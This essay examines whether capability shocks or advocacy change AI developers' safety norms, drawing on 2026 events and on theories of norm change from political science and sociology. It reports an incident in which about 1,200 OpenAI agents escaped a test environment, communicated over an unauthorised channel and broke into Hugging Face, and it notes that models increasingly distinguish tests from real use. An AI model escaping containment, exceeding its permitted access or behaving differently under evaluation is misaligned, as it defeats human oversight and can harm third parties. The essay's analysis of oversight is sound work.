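# What Changes AI Developers' Safety Norms: Capability Shocks or Advocacy and Epistemic Communities

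## What are AI developers' safety norms, and what might change them?

A safety norm in artificial intelligence is an expectation, shared among developers, about what a responsible developer does, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A developer that breaches a norm is expected to justify itself to its peers and the public. Few laws enforce these norms, and companies have adopted, weakened and revived the related practices several times since 2019. Some observers attribute these changes to sudden gains in what AI systems can do, accidents, competition and the threat of regulation. Others credit persuasion by campaigners, employees and scientists.

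One episode shows why it is hard to tell whether capability shocks or advocacy changes developers' safety norms. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his call within nine hours. Campaigners had made a similar request three years earlier in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Most of the industry carried on. The different response in 2026 could be due to changes in the models or in the arguments.

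By his own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) changed his mind about a slowdown because models became more capable. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. But an executive's account of his own change of mind is weak evidence when he also has regulators, customers and recruits to think about. Not everybody had changed his mind, since Kahn (2023) had listed Musk among the first signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a slowdown, although Berkowitz described him as having pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for one.

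### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for outputs the developer wants and penalised for others. A trained model with tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, can work as an AI agent, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that performs complex tasks in pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight.

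The best-known safety practices come just before release. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer systematically tests whether a model could do things like help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Red teaming is less scripted. People act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. In a staged release, the developer first releases a weaker version or limits access to a few users, then widens access as it learns how people use the model. OpenAI made this practice well known in 2019, when it published small versions of GPT-2, a text generator, months before the full one.

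Such practices can become less useful even while everyone still follows them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. A developer could keep following the norm of testing but learn less from it every year.

Recursive self-improvement, a term that recurs in the arguments of 2026, is a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems, which then do that work better still. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed his own company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

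### Norms, practices and what a study can measure

A safety practice is what a developer does to reduce risk, whether or not a norm requires it. Developers can follow a practice without accepting it as a norm. For example, a company may red-team its models only because a large customer insists on it, and would stop without embarrassment if the customer left. Another company may accept that it ought to test before release, but skip the test to meet a deadline and explain why afterwards. The explanation is good evidence of a norm, since the company would have no reason to excuse breaking a rule that nobody held.

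By that standard, it is doubtful that pacing had become a norm by the end of 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Developers can't owe an excuse for exceeding a limit until they agree on what counts as exceeding it. On 22 November, Pachocki was still urging them to create "shared norms" for evaluating their next models, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki also proposed common limits on development, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim raised a rather damaging technical objection. Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so comparing the scores directly would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

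A study of norms can measure public statements, written commitments or costly practice, and it may reach a different verdict with each.

Public statements take the least effort, since a company can make one in an afternoon. Examples include Altman's remark on 12 September that "we need to pace the frontier" and Pachocki's essay. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian news report, pointed out that the essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. Statements still matter because later breaches are measured against them.

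Outsiders can hold a company to its written commitments. The main kind is the frontier safety policy, a published document in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Many policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability fixed in advance that trigger stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025. That count doesn't measure how companies behave, since a company can publish a policy without changing its daily work, or rewrite it when its models approach a threshold.

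What a developer gives up for safety is evidence of its norms. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects. Anthropic also added a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). These steps are much stronger evidence than a social media post, but the public knows of the delay from Amodei's own account and cannot see when the training run would otherwise have started. The delay also did not affect any model then on sale.

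A single pledge can pass through all these levels. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A researcher who counted only statements would have dated the change to September for both companies.

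### Material pressure

Material pressure is a change in costs, gains or dangers that would change a developer's behavior even if its beliefs about its duties stayed the same. For example, a company responds to material pressure if it tightens security after a theft and would have done so even with no view on what it owes the public. According to the material explanation, material pressure causes most changes in safety norms. Such pressures include capability shocks, incidents, competition and expected regulation, which need separate treatment because they can push norms in opposite directions.

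A capability shock is a sudden, visible gain in what AI systems can do, larger or earlier than developers had planned for. Pachocki described something close to one at OpenAI. According to the Free Press Journal, researchers there upgraded a model and then watched answers to long-standing mathematical questions arrive one after another in an office chat thread. A gain like that can frighten a developer into caution, but it also makes the next advance more valuable, so the developer loses more by waiting.

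An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted scope. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame reported that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the break-in. People in the industry learned about the agents' abilities as well as their behaviour, which is why incidents are easy to confuse with capability shocks. The two can call for different responses. A developer may respond to an incident by repairing the test environment and continuing at the same speed, but after a capability shock there may be nothing specific to repair.

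Competition can weaken or strengthen safety norms. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" to describe rivals progressively cutting safety precautions to gain an advantage. Amodei claims that a "race to the top" counteracts this, because rivalry for staff, customers and reputation makes companies copy one another's safety practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and does not name the practices, and the claim flatters his company, but researchers could test it by comparing the dates on which practices spread with the movement of staff. Competition between countries adds a further limit, since Amodei argued in September that American companies can slow down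 only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

Expected regulation can influence developers before any law exists. In September 2026 members of the US Congress were pressing for action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their talk was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. The prospect of a law can also delay good practice, because a company that expects its rivals to face the same rule next year has a reason to wait for it.

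### Advocacy, staff and experts

According to the persuasion explanation, developers change their safety norms because someone has convinced them to see the risk, or their duties, differently. Advocacy is any deliberate effort, from inside or outside the companies, to persuade or press developers to change their practice. The 2023 letter is a clear example of outside advocacy. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, and its sponsors had no power over the laboratories beyond publicity.

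Staff pressure is harder to classify. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to do so, but asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole frontier. The signatories included senior figures such as Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so it isn't obvious that this was a case of staff pressing management.

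Other employees spoke to journalists or left. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Tom's Hardware's summary of her report, *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, added that some employees wanted development to stop at once. A colleague's warning may convince an executive that a model is dangerous, or only that good researchers are about to resign. Losing researchers is a material concern, so staff pressure belongs partly to the material explanation, and a study that counts every staff letter as persuasion will overstate the effect of argument.

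Expert communities work more slowly. The political scientist Peter Haas calls them epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing the field has to an official statement of expert opinion. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report does not recommend specific policies, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records, so he is both an advocate and a member of the expert community.

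The two explanations conflict over how people interpret events. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face break-in was easy to dismiss, because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. He was alarmed because he inferred that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could do catastrophic harm. Somebody without a prior theory of how AI systems go wrong might have seen only an embarrassing security failure, which favours persuasion as the explanation. On the other side, Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, and a decade of such ideas had not led him to call for a slower pace before the summer of 2026.

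### Why the answer matters for action

Advocates have limited money and limited access to the people who decide. If argument can change developers' norms in quiet times, advocates should spend now on persuading executives, researchers and the public. If norms change mainly after shocks, much of that persuasion will fail even when the arguments are good, and advocates would do better to draft rules, design tests and train evaluators in advance, so that these are ready if an executive wants to adopt something in the week after an incident. Amodei could propose embedded evaluators in September and name METR as a candidate because METR already existed and had investigated the break-in.

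Preparation and persuasion may also depend on each other. When Amodei introduces the phrase "pacing the frontier", he links to the employees' statement of the same name, published two months earlier. The link suggests that others had already developed the vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the statement changed his mind. Waiting for shocks is also risky because the next one may do far more damage than the last.

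### Chronology

- **February–November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- **2025:** Twelve companies publish or update frontier safety policies.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 2026:** Employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
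- **6 September 2026:** Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" in an essay, *An Alien Mind*.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it.
- **Late September 2026:** OpenAI drops the release of the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after poorer results in safety tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.
- **22 November 2026:** Pachocki proposes common limits on training.
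- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model.

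## How do political scientists explain why norms appear, spread and decay?

The main theories of how norms change come from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. No government stands above states to enforce rules, yet most states gave women the vote, many gave up land mines, and they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Political scientists disagree about whether experts, campaigners, wars or self-interest caused these changes. AI developers also face few enforceable rules, so the same theories yield predictions about them. These predictions need some care because political scientists developed the theories with governments in mind.

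### Experts and uncertainty

Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities explains how specialists shape what leaders want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in world politics, argued that leaders who don't understand a problem cannot simply pursue their interests, because they don't know which policy would serve them, so they ask specialists.

Haas argued that an epistemic community differs from other groups because it combines four features. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs about which policies would change a problem, internal standards for deciding which claims count as knowledge, and the aim of applying their professional skills to a particular set of problems. An interest group may share values and a policy aim without agreeing on the facts, and a profession such as economics may agree on methods without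 agreeing on values. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

Experts gain influence under uncertainty because leaders' usual guides to action stop working. Leaders who cannot tell who will gain or lose from a policy cannot identify their allies, so calculations about power are not much help. Standard procedures may also fail in a situation nobody planned for. Haas thought leaders often need a crisis before they notice how little they understand, so shocks have a place in his theory too. He added that experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding. When an AI evaluator publishes a frightening test result, for example, it is hard to tell whether the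 capability or the expert influenced the company.

In Haas's own case study, atmospheric scientists framed the threat to the ozone layer early in the international debate and identified specific policies for governments to adopt. Corporate atmospheric scientists kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

Haas concluded that the distribution of power strongly limits how far governments follow experts' preferences. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, and to share the blame if it fails. It is unclear how much experts need to agree to have influence, since Adler (1992) suggested that the community behind nuclear arms control was several factions with some common ground. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research had looked only at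 groups of scientists, and in single cases. Researchers who pick one case in which experts mattered cannot learn from it how often experts fail to influence policy.

If AI safety researchers form such a community, Haas's theory predicts that executives will turn to it when they least understand their own models. The resulting policies should contain the researchers' particular ideas as well as general caution. Companies with many such researchers should also adopt policies earlier than equally exposed companies with few. The theory would be hard to defend if both kinds of company adopted the same rules at the same time, or if executives consulted researchers and then did what they had already planned.

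### The life cycle of a norm

Campaigners play a larger part in the best-known theory of how norms spread. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the justifications people offer. For example, when the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them.

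"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes three stages in the life of a norm. The norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people who promote a norm before others accept it, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. One of the paper's examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough states adopt the norm, it cascades, and others follow partly because their peers have. Finally, officials internalise the norm and follow it without thinking about alternatives.

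| Stage | Who drives it | Why they act | What to look for among AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs with an organisation behind them | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Named advocates who pressed a company before it acted |
| Cascade | Early adopters, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Late adopters who cite their peers and faced little pressure at home |
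| Internalisation | Professions, bureaucracies, habit | The practice seems obvious | Staff who follow a practice and find it odd that anyone would ask why |

Women's suffrage is their main evidence that different causes work at different stages. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, all under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries where no domestic movement was pressing for it, so a researcher who studied only this later group would conclude that campaigners hardly mattered.

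Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between emergence and cascade at about a third of states. Twenty countries were roughly a third of the total in 1930, and so were the 60 that supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, seven months before 124 accepted the treaty. Some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, so the support of France and Britain, which produced land mines, mattered more than that of a country that had none. But Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict when it will, so the threshold describes past cases more than it predicts new ones.

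Political scientists are better at explaining which norms spread. Clear, specific norms spread more easily than vague ones. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people also spread more easily, especially when the causal chain is short. A norm against AI systems that help users stalk somebody should therefore spread more easily than one against training a model that might, several steps later, escape human control. Wording also matters. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and tied it to the existing campaign on violence against women. The move from "pause" in 2023 to "pacing" in 2026 may be a similar reframing, since pacing lets a company keep developing models and so conflicts less with what its staff and investors already value.

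If the life cycle holds for AI, companies that adopt a practice late should need less pushing than the pioneers did. The theory would be weakened if latecomers needed just as much, or if companies adopted the practice independently after the same shock. A cascade is hard to distinguish from separate reactions to a shared shock. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, three rival executives agreed within nine hours, which looks like a cascade, but all of them had also watched the same models improve.

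### Acting on consequences and acting on what is appropriate

A theory of norms needs to explain why people obey norms at all. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, contrast two logics of action. Under a logic of consequences, people choose whatever they expect to serve their existing preferences. Under a logic of appropriateness, they follow the rules that go with a role or identity. As Finnemore and Sikkink put it, a person reasoning this way asks what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their position is supposed to do.

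An AI company could test its models for dangerous abilities under either logic. One executive might order tests because a scandal would cost more than testing. Another might order them because a responsible laboratory tests its models, just as a surgeon washes her hands without estimating the chance of a lawsuit. The two executives act the same way until the costs change. Suppose a rival releases early and the tests would delay a launch by a month. The first executive should drop the tests once they would cost more than a scandal. The second should hesitate, look for a way to keep them, and offer an excuse if she fails. If companies drop safety practices in the same quarter that the incentive for them disappears, appropriateness explains very little of their behaviour.

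March and Olsen argue that students of international politics focus too much on consequences and so underestimate behaviour based on rules and identity. Students of AI companies are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake, because the companies' public documents describe almost every decision in the language of responsibility. The two motives can also operate in sequence, as when a company copies a rival's practice to win recruits and the recruits then treat it as simply how things are done. Norm entrepreneurs also plan rationally how to change what other people want, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "strategic social construction".

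### Shocks that discredit an idea, and ideas that replace it

The theories so far don't explain why persuasion may go on for decades without much effect and then succeed in a year, or why some enormous shocks change nothing. Jeffrey Legro's *Whence American Internationalism* (2000) explains both by dividing change into two steps. In the first, events discredit an old idea and it collapses. In the second, people consolidate around a new one, but only if a credible replacement is available. Without one, they tend to drift back to the old idea.

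Legro compares the United States after the two world wars. Both wars were huge shocks, but the country gave up its tradition of avoiding foreign entanglements only after the second. He attributes the difference to what Americans expected. In 1917 the country broke with the tradition by entering a European war, and many Americans found the results disappointing, which strengthened the tradition. Before 1941 the country largely followed the tradition but was drawn into war anyway. This time the old idea had failed, and internationalists had an alternative ready.

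So the size of a shock matters less than whether people were following the old idea when things went wrong. A disaster that follows a breach of a norm strengthens the norm, because its defenders can say that they warned everyone, but if people were obeying the norm, the disaster makes them question whether it works. In *Whence Causal Mechanisms?*, a comment on Legro's article, Jackson and Nexon credit him with showing that any study of such change must consider prior beliefs, outside events and dissenting views together.

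In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, so the company was carrying out a recognised safety practice when the harm occurred. Had it released the agents untested, the obvious lesson would have been that developers should test. Because they escaped during a test, Legro's theory predicts doubts about the older idea that developers can move fast as long as they test in isolation first. It also predicts that this idea will be replaced only if somebody had already worked out an alternative. The 2023 open letter offered a replacement, a six-month pause, but no comparable failure had yet discredited the industry's way of working.

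Research on economic policy uses similar reasoning. *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy* (Campbell 2002) reviews work on paradigms, the assumptions that officials take for granted and that limit which policies they consider. On this view, officials replace a paradigm when they face a problem for which it has no clear answer. In the 1970s, persistent inflation coincided with slow growth and high unemployment, and Keynesianism lost its place as the guide to policy. The economic damage and the lack of an explanation for it both mattered. An AI incident that engineers can attribute to a badly configured server would not have this effect, even if it was embarrassing, but one that nobody could explain with existing methods might.

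Evidence against Legro's theory would include a new safety norm that took hold with no earlier advocates and no drafted proposal, or a company that saw a practice fail and responded for years by doing more of the same. The theory's weak point is the word "credible", since a researcher can easily call a replacement credible just because it won. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher has to measure credibility before the shock, for instance by counting the people working on the alternative and checking whether anybody had tried it on a small scale.

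### Windows for decision and events that focus attention

Legro explains changes in what a whole group believes, while John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how a single proposal reaches the point of decision. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and found that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently. Crises, statistics or complaints draw attention to problems. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone has identified a problem the proposals could solve. Politics changes with elections, appointments and the public mood.

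A policy window is a short period in which the three can meet. A crisis or a change of government opens it. A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to invest time and reputation in a proposal, then uses the window to attach a solution to the problem. Windows close quickly because people feel they have dealt with the matter, news coverage shifts to other topics, or the official who cared about it leaves.

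Companies have rough equivalents of Kingdon's problems, proposals and politics. An incident or a worrying test result supplies the problem, researchers and outside groups supply proposals, and politics includes the board, large customers, staff morale and the mood in Congress. Kingdon's theory predicts that the measures companies adopt after a shock will predate it, and that most adoption will happen within months of the shock. The theory would be wrong about AI if companies regularly invented their safeguards from scratch after incidents, or adopted ready-made proposals at a steady rate whatever was happening.

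Kingdon and Legro can both be right about the same episode. A company may adopt embedded evaluators during a window because the proposal is ready and the chief executive needs an answer for reporters, even though its managers' views on what they owe the public don't change. The company would then have a new practice without a new norm, and the practice should be easier to reverse once the window closes. Researchers who want to know which theory applies therefore need to look again a year or two later.

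In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the shocks themselves, which he called focusing events. He defined these as sudden, uncommon events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Earthquakes led to more discussion of policy in Congress than hurricanes did, even though hurricanes are frequent and very destructive. Birkland attributed much of the difference to earthquake scientists and engineers having formed a community with proposals to promote, while no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

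This finding suggests that shocks and advocacy multiply each other's effects. A shock produces sympathy and repairs if the field has no organised experts, and few people read the experts' reports if there has been no shock. If so, there may be no good answer to what share of a change each one caused, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A researcher can still ask whether the change would have happened without one of them.

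Part of Birkland's definition fits AI badly because a developer usually learns of trouble in its own models before anyone else, whereas everybody learns of an earthquake at once. The developer can repair the fault quietly, or choose when and how to announce it. A company may also disclose an incident to justify a policy change it has already decided to make, so that the disclosure appears to have caused the change. Birkland's theory predicts larger changes after incidents on subjects with organised experts, such as loss of control over agents, than after equally serious incidents on subjects without them. If changes depended only on the amount of damage, his theory would add little to the material explanation.

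### How norms weaken and disappear

Finnemore and Sikkink note that many norms never reach a tipping point, but their life cycle has no stage for decline. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) added one, using the prohibition of torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as its case. American officials acted as norm revisionists, meaning entrepreneurs who try to weaken a norm, and argued for exceptions and narrower definitions of torture. Once respectable people publicly debated whether torture might be justified, not everybody took the prohibition for granted any more. McKeown warned that a powerful state's revision could set off a cascade in reverse, as other governments cited its example.

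Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), put more weight on conduct than on argument. A norm is in danger when one actor breaks it and nobody punishes the violation, because others then see that they can break it too. Whether a new norm replaces it depends on whether a competing one is available. The logic resembles Legro's, except that a violator weakens the norm instead of an outside event.

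Open disagreement alone is weak evidence that a norm is decaying. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Two companies may agree that new models need testing but argue over whether a minor update needs a full round of tests. Their argument may even make the norm clearer. A company that calls pre-release testing a waste of time disputes the norm's validity. A researcher who counts both kinds of criticism together could wrongly conclude that a norm is decaying.

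*Regime dynamics*, an article on the rise and fall of international regimes, attributes changes in established arrangements to internal contradictions, shifts in power and outside forces. AI safety norms face all three pressures. A norm of staged release contradicts itself if there are enough early users to do the harm that staging is meant to prevent. Power shifts when a company that signed no pledges catches up with those that did. An outside force such as a technical change can make a practice ineffective without anyone opposing it, as happens when models learn to recognise tests. Theories of contestation explain little about this last kind of change because it involves no revisionist and no observable violation.

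For AI companies, the theories of decay predict that the first open breach by a leading developer will matter more than later ones, and that its rivals' reaction will matter more than the breach itself. The norm may gain strength if rivals criticise the breach and customers leave, but if rivals quietly shorten their own tests, the reverse cascade has begun. The prediction fails if a norm survives a series of unpunished breaches, or if companies abandon it together without any earlier violation. Abandoning it together in this way would suggest a common material cause.

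### From states to companies

Some evidence supports applying these theories below the level of states. Finnemore and Sikkink report that legal scholars found norm entrepreneurs and cascades inside the United States, which has courts and police. They also mention environmental campaigners who bypassed governments and pressed companies directly, including McDonald's over its foam sandwich boxes. But four differences affect the predictions.

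The one-third threshold for a norm to tip means little when there are so few frontier developers. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, so a third is four. Read literally, the threshold was met for pacing on 12 September 2026, when the heads of four companies supported it. The idea of a critical actor is more useful with numbers this small. Testing for dangerous abilities does some good even if one company refuses, but pacing may fail if a single company at the frontier refuses. Nearly every leading developer is therefore critical to pacing, so it should be much harder to establish.

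Following a norm can be riskier for a company than for a state. States seldom disappear because they followed one, but a company that falls a year behind may lose its investors and best staff. A company's restraint should therefore depend more on what its rivals do than a state's does. Rivalry also gives companies reasons to seek esteem, since customers and recruits can choose among them. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states insecure about their standing adopt new norms most eagerly. Among AI developers, the most eager adopters would then be newcomers who want to be taken seriously, or a leader trying to recover from a scandal.

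Staff move between AI companies far more easily than officials move between governments. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how professional training instils values as well as skills, and engineers can carry both to a new employer. This should make norms spread faster and make their spread harder to trace. Haas could distinguish the scientists who gave advice from the ministers who received it. But in an AI company the expert may be a founder with a large shareholding, so a researcher cannot easily tell advice from self-interest, or say who persuaded whom.

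Finally, companies are subject to governments. Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a government can require a practice before any cascade starts. Law can also make restraint respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Lawrence Lessig's study of how gentlemen in the American South stopped duelling. Lessig argued that banning duellists from public office helped because a man could then refuse a challenge by citing his duty to serve, without looking like a coward. An executive who would like to slow down but fears looking beaten might welcome a rule for the same reason. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want the norm but be unable to follow it alone.

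### Do norms only follow interests?

Realists, who explain state behavior by power and security, doubt that norms cause much. In their view, powerful states promote the norms that suit them, weaker states comply when complying requires little of them or refusing is dangerous, and all of them describe the result in moral language. The land mine treaty can support this view. The United States refused to join because it thought it needed the weapon, and some of the states that joined had no mines to give up.

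The realist objection, applied to AI, is that leading companies will favour limits that preserve their lead, and those behind will call the limits unfair. If so, the details of a proposal deserve more attention than its stated purpose. For example, Pachocki suggested measuring models by perplexity, and a direct comparison of scores would have favoured his own company over Anthropic. This does not show that he intended the advantage, but realists would expect such coincidences to be common. They would struggle to explain a company that repeatedly backed limits that burdened it more than its rivals.

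Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, reply that a state's interests can't be inferred from its position alone. Before 1930 the suffrage movement had to persuade many women that the vote was in their interest. The Red Cross had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. The order in which states adopted women's suffrage is also hard for realists to explain, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. An AI company's interests are at least as open to interpretation. Whether a faster release serves its shareholders depends on how likely its managers think a disaster is, and they have very little experience on which to base an estimate.

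Governments can become bound even by promises they made insincerely. Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) list the "spiral model" of Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink among the early models of norm change. In that model, a government under pressure over human rights makes concessions to quiet its critics, who then press it to keep its word until going back on it becomes damaging. A realist can answer that the government keeps its promises to avoid the consequences of breaking them. Constructivists reply that there would be no consequences if no one thought promises of that kind should be kept.

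The constructivist reply also has a weakness. If every interest depends on beliefs, any behaviour can be attributed to some belief, and the theory rules nothing out. It becomes testable when researchers identify the beliefs beforehand, from memos or testimony, and check whether companies in similar material positions acted differently because their managers believed different things. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the usual choice between norms and interests, because following a norm can be self-interested. On their view, a manager who adopts a safety practice to protect the company's reputation is pursuing an interest, but one that exists only because other people already expect the practice.

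## How do sociologists explain why organisations adopt or drop a practice?

Sociologists who study organisations have found that schools, hospitals and companies often resemble one another more than their tasks require, and that their written rules are a poor guide to what staff do. An AI developer may likewise adopt a safety practice simply because its rivals have one, even if nobody argued for it or forced the company to adopt it. Its staff may also stop following a practice without anyone deciding to drop it.

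### Three routes to similarity

DiMaggio and Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) gives the best-known account of isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. It argues that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main source of this similarity, acting through coercive, mimetic and normative processes.

Coercive pressure is a form of material pressure that comes from anyone an organisation depends on, such as a government or a large customer. An AI developer would face it if a defence ministry bought only from companies that let outsiders test their models.

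Mimetic pressure arises when organisations don't know what works and so copy peers that look successful. For example, a developer that doesn't know how much testing is enough might borrow a respected rival's capability thresholds. Haas expected uncertain leaders to consult experts, but here they look to competitors. A copied policy should differ in content from one based on expert advice, because it will probably include the rival's peculiarities even where they suit the copier's models badly.

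Normative pressure comes mostly from professions, whose members share an idea of how their work should be done. A researcher who learned to run dangerous-capability evaluations at one company may insist on them at the next. This is close to persuasion, although the researcher may have become convinced years earlier and somewhere else.

An organisation that copies another may have faced no threat and heard no argument, so copying fits neither the material nor the persuasion explanation very well. A study that attributes every adoption to a shock or an advocate will therefore exaggerate the effect of both.

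Young AI companies show traces of all three pressures. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American firms. Those making medical products complained about the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, and some looked for loopholes. Most welcomed privacy law, and some followed it before it applied to them. Both are legal requirements, so compulsion alone can't explain the difference. The entrepreneurs agreed with the values behind privacy law but thought the approval process arbitrary. One founder had first considered venture capital "because that's what you're told to do", which seems to reflect mimetic pressure. Several checked their models by the standards of academic science even though investors showed little interest. These firms were small and short of money, so a frontier developer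 may find such pressures easier to resist.

The evidence that organisations converge is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reviewed decades of research and found that most studies traced how a practice spread without checking whether the organisations became more alike. The few that checked had mixed results. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that British public bodies largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on common practices. Kraatz and Zajac found that American colleges' programmes became less alike over time, as competition pushed colleges to stand out. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell did not claim that convergence matters more than divergence. AI companies have a similar reason to differ, since a developer that attracts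 recruits with its safety record gains less from a practice once every rival has it.

### Policies on paper

Copying a policy is easier than carrying it out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, goals and written policies) from its daily work. They argued that much formal structure reflects what society considers proper and rational. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which helps it attract investment and survive, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

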